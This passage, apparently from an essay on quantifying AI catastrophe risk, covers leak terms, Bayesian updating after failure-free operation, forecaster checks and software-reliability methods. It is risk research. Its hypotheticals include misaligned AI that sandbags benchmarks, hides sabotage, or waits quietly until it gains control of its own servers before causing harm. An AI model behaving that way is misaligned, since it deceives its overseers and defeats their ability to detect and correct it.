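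The "not A" case includes missing causes, so an analyst who uses both this correction and a leak can easily count the same doubt twice. One solution is to use the leak for causes outside the model and "not A" only for errors in the part the model covers, such as a benchmark score that is too low because the system sandbagged.

A second argument for safety helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%, and the corrected risk falls from 0.195% to about 0.105%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the risk falls only to 0.15%.

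The 2% risk assumed for a faulty model is the hardest number to defend. If it were 0.5%, the corrected risk would be 0.12%, and if it were 20%, about 1.1%. Ord and colleagues suggest working backwards from the risk that people are willing to accept. If a regulator's limit is 0.15% a year, the system meets it only if the risk with a faulty model is below 1.1%. The developer then has to justify that bound, which is easier to argue about than an exact figure.

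### Incidents of a new type

Where there are records of past incidents, they offer some evidence about what a list of causes leaves out. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a type nobody has seen before is

P(new type) ≈ n₁ / n,

where n is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

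A hypothetical log of 40 incidents with AI agents contains 18 leaks of private data, 12 unauthorized payments, 6 deleted databases and 4 incidents that were each the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 4/40, or 10%. This is because, if we remove one incident from the log at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its type will be missing from the other 39 only if it is one of those four.

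The method assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which makes them exchangeable. A log from last year's agents may be a poor guide to new agents with access to more tools. Jackson and colleagues add that incidents are reported selectively and that the records often lack detail about what the AI system did.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. If each of the 40 incidents counts as its own type, the estimated chance that the next one will be a new type is 100%, and if all 40 count as "agent failures", it is zero. The estimate is a share of incidents, so the analyst needs an incident rate to get a risk per year.

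The 10% also doesn't measure severity. The next new type of incident could be a misdirected email or the loss of a power grid. The log contains no catastrophes, so applying the formula to catastrophes alone gives zero divided by zero. An analyst can use Good-Turing estimation to detect that a list of causes is far from complete, but not to estimate the leak term for a catastrophe.

### Choosing how to report an omission

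The workshop favored using several competing models. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where forecasters weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather and combine the results. AI catastrophe models have no such record, so the weights would be credences. Drouin and colleagues say that nuclear analysts can also weight rival models, but usually choose one and check whether a credible alternative would change the decision.

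Rival models are most useful when people disagree about how a known danger works, and less useful when all the modelers have missed a cause. If three models give probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 3%, their average of 1.5% includes nothing for a cause that all three leave out.

Widening the interval around the estimate is a poor way to account for causes the model leaves out. A missing cause can only add to the risk, but stretching a range of 0.5% to 1.5% into one of 0% to 2% can leave the average at 1%. Readers who see a wider interval for the success rate of phishing may also conclude that better data on phishing would help, when the doubt is about the missing causes.

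A qualitative statement, such as "this estimate covers nine types of cyberattack and nothing else", avoids false precision. It is probably the best choice when the modeler has no idea how large the omission is. But a reader whose risk limit is 2% will compare that limit with the printed estimate of 1% and may ignore the warning.

Safety margins prevent that mistake, but they still require a number for the risk from omitted causes. If the limit on total risk is 2% and a regulator requires the modeled risk to be below 0.5%, the regulator is allowing up to about 1.5% for those causes. A leak term makes this allowance explicit. It seems best to print the leak on its own line beside the modeled risk, so that readers can replace it with their own estimate.

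### Where the number comes from

One objection is that the 2% leak is invented, since nobody has counted the unknown causes. A developer could choose 0.01% where a critic would choose 10%. If the modeled risk is 0.1%, a 2% leak will dominate the total, and the analysis of attack steps will hardly affect it.

The objection is right about the weakness of the evidence, but leaving out the leak means using zero, which is also a number and one that almost nobody believes. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add that anyone who suspects a model is incomplete must already have some belief about the total risk. They use that belief to work out the leak. If T is the total probability of failure and K the probability from known causes, then

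leak = (T − K) / (1 − K).

Rockets suit this method because there have been many launches. Everett and Dezfuli put the lowest failure rate launch vehicles have achieved at around one in 200. If a model of a new rocket's known faults gives a failure rate of one in 1,000, and the analyst expects the rocket to match the best earlier ones, the leak is about 0.4%, so unlisted causes account for four fifths of the risk. Such a ratio is realistic, since the Space Shuttle program's early risk assessment identified only a small fraction of the risk that later came to light.

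No equivalent record exists for AI catastrophes. An analyst could compare a model's total for ordinary cybercrime with the losses that police and insurers report, but the total for an AI takeover would be somebody's judgment, like the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for catastrophes that bypass his six steps. Such a leak is a credence based on little evidence, so the analyst should show how the conclusion changes across a wide range of values.

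A leak should also include only the risk that the decision would add. Ord and colleagues discuss the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Similarly, if competitors offer similar AI systems, part of a leak may remain even if a company withholds its own. If 1.5 percentage points of a 2% leak would remain, only the other 0.5 points count against releasing the system.

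### Compounding the leak

As with any other risk, compounding the leak over several years is right only if the missing causes produce harm independently each year at a known rate. This condition is easy to overlook in a spreadsheet, where the leak looks like any other annual rate. The table shows three beliefs that all justify a leak of 2% for the first year.

| What the analyst believes | Risk over 1 year | Risk over 20 years |
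|---|---|---|
| Unlisted causes strike at a known rate of 2% a year | 2% | 33% |
| 20% credence that an unlisted cause exists, with a 10% chance a year if it does | 2% | 18% |
| 2% credence in a hidden flaw that causes a disaster in the first year | 2% | 2% |

If the leak stands for a single flaw in one AI system, the modeler should count it once, however many companies deploy that system.

Dividing a model into scenarios can also inflate the leak. If nine scenarios each have a separate 2% leak, the combined leak is 17%, even if the modeler added all nine leaks because of one general worry about having missed something. The modeler should include that kind of worry once, at the top of the model, and note how much of it is a credence that some missing cause exists and how much is a rate at which that cause would produce harm.

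## How estimates should change with time and evidence

Years without a catastrophe are evidence about whether a missing cause of harm exists, but they give no reason to revise a rate the analyst already knows. Some other estimates should fall as time passes even when the rate is known.

If the chance of catastrophe is known to be 1% each year, the risk over 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the risk over the remaining 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The estimate falls only because fewer years remain. The analyst has learned nothing about the hazard, so the risk over any new 30-year period is still 26%.

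At the start, the analyst could have predicted this fall with 90% confidence. It may seem that the analyst should therefore have said 18% straight away. But there was also a 9.6% chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years, which would have raised the credence to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is

0.096 × 100% + 0.904 × 18.2% = 26%.

The same balance holds for any hypothesis H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up:

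P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The left side is the present credence. The right side is the average of the credences the analyst could hold after finding out about E, so the expected future credence equals the present one. The credence can still be more likely to fall than to rise, because a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise. The equality also means that if finding E would raise a credence, looking for E and not finding it must lower that credence, if only slightly.

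### Four inputs after five safe years

Four analysts each estimate that an AI system poses a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the system then runs for 60 months without one. Their new estimates should differ because they meant different things by 5%.

The first analyst knows that the chance of catastrophe is 5% each month, so the estimate stays at 5%. In practice, 60 months without a catastrophe would have only a 4.6% chance at that rate, so the analyst should then start to doubt that the rate was known.

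The second doesn't know the constant monthly rate p and starts with the earlier Beta(1, 19) distribution, whose density is proportional to (1 − p)¹⁸. The chance of 60 safe months is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the new density is proportional to (1 − p)⁷⁸. This is a Beta(1, 79) distribution, with an average of 1/80, or 1.25%.

The third has a 5% credence that the system is misaligned, and thinks that a misaligned system would do catastrophic harm with a 2% chance each month. An aligned one never would. The new credence in misalignment is

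(0.05 × 0.98⁶⁰) / (0.05 × 0.98⁶⁰ + 0.95) = 0.0149 / 0.9649 = 1.5%.

The fourth also has a 5% credence in misalignment, but thinks a misaligned system would wait for an opportunity that hasn't yet come, such as control of its own servers. If such a system had a 99% chance of staying quiet for 60 months, replacing 0.98⁶⁰ with 0.99 in the same formula gives a credence of 4.95%.

| What the 5% stood for | The 5% after 60 safe months | Risk over the first 60 months | Risk over the next 60 months |
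|---|---|---|---|
| A known monthly rate | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| The average of an unknown monthly rate | 1.25% | 76% | 43% |
| Misalignment that shows itself with a 2% chance each month | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Misalignment that waits for an opportunity | 4.95% | 0.05% | Nearly 5% if the opportunity comes |

In the last row, the risk rises a hundredfold after a record with no failures. An analyst who is unsure whether a misaligned system would wait might split the initial 5% equally between systems that would and systems that wouldn't. Sixty safe months then lower the total only to 3.3%, and the waiting kind makes up 77% of it.

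A short safe record is weak evidence against a danger, even one that is present from the first step. The blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example about sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin will use a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other there is no chance. Someone who starts with even odds should still give the dangerous theory 48.5% after three new weapons and no nuclear attack. That probability would fall to 5% only after about 146 new weapons without an attack.

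An analyst can learn much faster from smaller incidents. Jackson and colleagues list capability benchmarks, staged attacks and observed incidents as data for updating a risk model. If a misaligned system would also commit minor, visible sabotage in 10% of months, 60 months without any would lower a 5% credence in misalignment to about 0.01%. This inference works only if a misaligned system would misbehave in small matters as well as large ones, which the fourth analyst doubts.

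### Predictable changes of mind

Carlsmith discussed the expectation rule in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. One of its examples, which Katja Grace suggested, is a boat on a river. You are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, after a mile you will pass a sign that tells you so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your credence will drop to zero. You should expect to become more worried, even though you will probably survive.

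Carlsmith's six-step estimate of 5% implied a risk of about 8% if advanced, planning AI systems proved feasible, so he should have expected his estimate to rise to about 8% as such systems arrived. He writes that he would then have been about 92% sure that all would be well while looking at machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion. He realized that he would be more frightened than that, and concluded that the 5% had been too low when he wrote it.

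If a consistent person's credence in catastrophe is now p, they should think the chance of it ever reaching x times p is at most 1/x. Someone at 5%, for example, can't give more than a 10% chance to reaching 50%, because their expected future credence would then exceed 5%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%. A person with that credence should allow at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%.

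Carlsmith also applies the rule to himself. His estimate more than doubled soon after he published it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely. He allows that he may have received enough new evidence to justify the change, but he may also simply have been wrong, and he would rather admit that than defend an old number for consistency. That seems right, because the rule limits which credences a person can sensibly hold at one time and is not a reason to stay close to a bad starting estimate.

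Carlsmith also suggests that people should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth, though he makes exceptions for cases like the waterfall. A commenter objected that someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe every year will grow calmer each year until it happens. Carlsmith's suggestion holds for the average change in credence but not for the most likely one. With the 1% hazard, the credence that a catastrophe will happen within 30 years starts at 26%. In 37% of the histories where one does happen, it comes in the first decade and the credence jumps to 100%. In the other 63%, the first decade is safe and the credence falls to 18%. The average across these histories after ten years is 48%, well above 26%, even though the credence falls in most of them.

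Carlsmith recalls hearing someone worried about AI say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. This violates the expectation rule. If catching a model in sabotage would raise an analyst's credence in misalignment, a competent search for sabotage that finds none must lower it.

### Checking a forecaster's record

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a forecaster responded correctly to each piece of news, but they can check whether the changes as a whole are consistent with rational updating. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the credence written as a number from 0 to 1, so it is largest at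 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

The proof uses only the expectation rule, by which the next credence, π′, has expected value π. The expected squared change is therefore E(π′²) − π². The expected fall in uncertainty, π(1 − π) − E[π′(1 − π′)], also equals E(π′²) − π². Summing over the steps gives the result for a whole record.

For instance, someone watching two tosses of a fair coin starts with a 25% credence in two heads, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. Any other way of learning the answer from the same starting credence would have the same expected movement.

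Suppose a forecaster's published credence in an AI catastrophe by 2050 goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10%. The movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, and the uncertainty hasn't fallen. Someone who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of only 0.09 by the time the question is settled. However, one record like this is only weak evidence that the forecaster is updating irrationally. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a movement above 1.64, which would take about 41 changes of this size.

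Counting the swings gives a stronger test. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that each rise and each fall has a maximum probability. A rise from 10% to 30% has a probability of at most 1/3. A fall from 30% to 10% raises the credence in no catastrophe from 70% to 90%, so its probability is at most 7/9. Two rises and two falls between these levels therefore have a probability of at most (1/3 × 7/9)², or about 7%. The test is fair only if the tester chooses the two levels before looking at the record.

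Averages over many forecasts can show whether people revise their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied over 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most AI news is probably weak evidence about catastrophe, so week-to-week changes in a forecaster's estimate may be overreactions.

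The movement test is of little use for very small probabilities. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only when the total movement is at least 3, and a change from 1% to 2% contributes just 0.0001. A forecaster who is badly wrong can also pass. Someone who says 1% every year whatever happens passes because the test compares movement with the fall in uncertainty, and both are zero.

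### What failure-free operation can show

Software engineers have spent decades on the question of how much a clean record proves. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Suppose an assessor at first finds every failure rate λ equally credible, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

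∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The formula gives a system a 50% chance of running safely for as long again as it already has (t = t₀), so the assessor would need a billion safe hours to give even odds to another billion. An AI system that has run safely for one year would have a 50% chance of one more safe year and only a 9% chance of ten more.

Those odds are too pessimistic for most software, because people usually know more about a program than that it hasn't failed yet. But Littlewood and Strigini show that much of an assessor's confidence has to come from that other knowledge. An assessor who has tested a program for a thousand hours can be confident that it will run for a million without failure only if they essentially believed this before the test began. Testing also finds the rarest faults last. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused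 an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next model will be aligned. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, and the assessor started with no idea of its success rate, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten aligned models, there is still an 8% chance that the eleventh is misaligned. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that someone could tell that all ten were aligned.

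In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two engineers judged their earlier message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about whether the test setup was right then became the main limit. The engineers also wrote that they would now give more weight to the probability that software is perfect, meaning it will never fail in the relevant way.

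Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to explain how regulators can reasonably approve aircraft software after only about a thousand test flights. If the software is free of faults with probability c, and faulty software fails on each flight with probability q, the chance of n safe flights is

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

This is the earlier calculation for a hidden flaw, but it gives the probability of safety rather than failure, and that probability never falls below c. Rushby and colleagues add that regulators initially need only enough confidence for six months with a small fleet, not for the aircraft's whole life. Experience from those six months then supports approval for a larger fleet over the next six.

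The formula still needs a value for q, which nobody knows. Conservative Bayesian inference handles this by assuming the worst case consistent with what an assessor is willing to state. The assessor may state only part of a belief, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.001, an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers every distribution that fits the stated part, updates each one on the record, and reports the least favorable prediction.

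If a system was judged 95% likely to be free of catastrophic flaws and has since run safely for 60 months, its remaining risk depends on how often a flawed system would fail. One that failed often would probably have failed already, and one that failed extremely rarely would be unlikely to fail soon. The risk over the next 60 months is therefore highest, at 1.3%, if a flawed system fails at an intermediate rate of about 1.2% a month. The worst case over the next 600 months is 3.6%. Without the safe record, the worst case would have been 5% for either period, so the record is much stronger evidence of safety over the next five years than over the next fifty.

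Salako and Muhammad caution that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. The method also usually assumes that failures are independent once the rate is fixed, and they cite work showing that small departures from this assumption can change the result significantly. A system that waits for an opportunity departs far from it. Allowing for the possibility of such a system would put the worst case back at 5%.

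When test results are correlated, a run of successes can raise the estimated chance of failure elsewhere. Suppose an assessor considers two hypotheses about a system equally likely. Under the first, it fails on 0.1% of tasks in every workplace. Under the second, it fails on every task in 1% of workplaces and never fails in the rest. The system then completes 1,000 tasks in one workplace without failing. The chance of this is 37% under the first hypothesis and 99% under the second, so the assessor's credence in the second rises from 50% to 73%. The expected chance of failure on the first task in a new workplace therefore rises from 0.55% to about 0.76%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds the same effect in a more general model, where under the most cautious assumptions a long enough run of successes reduces confidence.

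Records can be ambiguous, for example when nobody knows whether an AI agent deleted a file by accident or on purpose. When the type of failure is uncertain, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence under each possible classification and using the lowest.

A claim of perfection is most useful when it is about a simple backup. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) study a complex system A backed up by a simple system B, where either can prevent an accident. The shutdown systems of the Sizewell B nuclear plant had this design. Let a be the chance that A fails on a given demand and b the probability that B is imperfect. An accident can happen only if A fails and B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does,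 so the chance of an accident on one demand is at most a × b.

This multiplication is safe because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which request arrives. Multiplying two failure rates isn't safe, since two fallible filters may both miss the same difficult request. With a = 0.1% and b = 1%, the bound is one in 100,000. If a and b are uncertain, the assessor has to average their product, which can be larger than the product of their averages if whatever makes A worse also makes B more likely to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby reserve the claim that B may be perfect for systems simple enough to analyze thoroughly, so the approach could suit a switch that cuts power to a data center but suits a second language model much less well.

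### Old evidence and new versions

A record of safe operation is evidence about a particular system in particular conditions, and AI developers change both every few months. After a change, engineers often either reuse the whole record or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) develops an intermediate approach for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer.

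An assessor is 90% confident that a car is no more dangerous in summer than in winter, because hazardous situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000 in each season. After 200 safe situations in summer and no winter record, the worst-case confidence that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000 is 84.4%. With 1,000 safe situations in winter as well, it is 89.9%. The winter record raises confidence about as much as 120 more safe situations in summer would, and further winter driving adds less and less.

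Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software the same and left software updates to future work. The earlier example of safety training shows how retraining an AI model affects the estimate. In that example, a misaligned model stayed misaligned 30% of the time, and a good one became misaligned 1% of the time. If a long safe record lowers the credence that the old model was misaligned from 10% to 2%, the credence that the new one is misaligned falls from 3.9% to 1.6%. The old model's record alone can never lower it below 1%, because that record contains no evidence about what the new training did.

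When capability rises, a past safety record can become almost useless for estimating risk. In the earlier example of a 10% credence in misalignment and a 0.1% annual chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, ten safe years would lower the credence only to 9.9%. If a successor had the same disposition but that annual chance rose to 50%, the risk would still be about 5% a year.

Attack records also become less informative when the threat changes. If an analyst has counted 20 attempts in ten years and attackers then get a much better tool, the analyst could give the old data a tenth of their weight, as if there had been two attempts in one year. Under the gamma distribution, the average attempt rate stays at two a year, but the standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 1.4. If the tool is likely to attract more attackers, the average should rise too. Evidence about how attackers responded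 to earlier tools may be a better guide than the old rate.

Old evidence remains relevant to the extent that a system or threat that is dangerous now would have made the old record look different. For example, a clean record on bookkeeping tasks is some evidence that a model won't misuse access to a bank's accounts if a model that would misuse it might also have cheated on the bookkeeping, but it is no evidence if such a model would have behaved perfectly until it had the access.

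### When nobody would be left to see the catastrophe

So far, a safe year has counted as evidence of safety. Carlsmith counts it that way too, with the qualification "anthropic effects aside". But if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to update, so anyone who looks at the record will find that humanity has survived, whether or not the system was dangerous. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence at all. If they are right and the harm in question was extinction, the third analyst's credence in misalignment should have stayed at 5%.

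The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. A spectator would suspect the same, and it would be strange if the prisoner, who knows the same facts, could not.

A betting argument supports Leslie's view. Imagine 1,000 worlds, of which 500 have a harmless AI system and 500 have one with a 50% chance of killing everyone in its first year. After a year, the 500 harmless worlds and about 250 of the dangerous ones still have survivors. About a third of the worlds with survivors have a dangerous system, so a survivor's credence that their system is dangerous should fall from 50% to 33%. Someone who planned to stay at 50% would agree in advance to bet, if they survived, at odds that lose money on average. The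 expectation rule also requires the fall, provided the analyst counts the worlds without survivors as worlds where the catastrophe happened.

The objection has more force when the record is older than the people who study it. The Earth has survived for billions of years, but only planets that survive can have observers. If the universe has a great many planets, some will have observers with clean records even if most planets are destroyed. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the resulting bias in records of past disasters the "anthropic shadow". The particle collider study that relied on the Earth's survival had the same flaw.

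Whether the record is then evidence depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers dispute. Suppose the hazard is either zero everywhere or high enough to destroy half of all planets. Every observer sees a clean record under both hypotheses, so someone who considers only what a typical observer sees will learn nothing from it. Someone who also treats their own existence as more likely in a universe with more observers will favor zero hazard by two to one.

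Analysts of AI systems are usually alive before the risky period begins and can write down their credences in advance. Leslie's case and the betting argument then apply directly, so it seems right to treat survival as ordinary evidence. An analyst who disagrees can still learn from whether disasters that would leave witnesses occur. If a dangerous system would be much more likely to kill a million people than to kill everyone, years without a disaster that kills a million are evidence of safety on either view.
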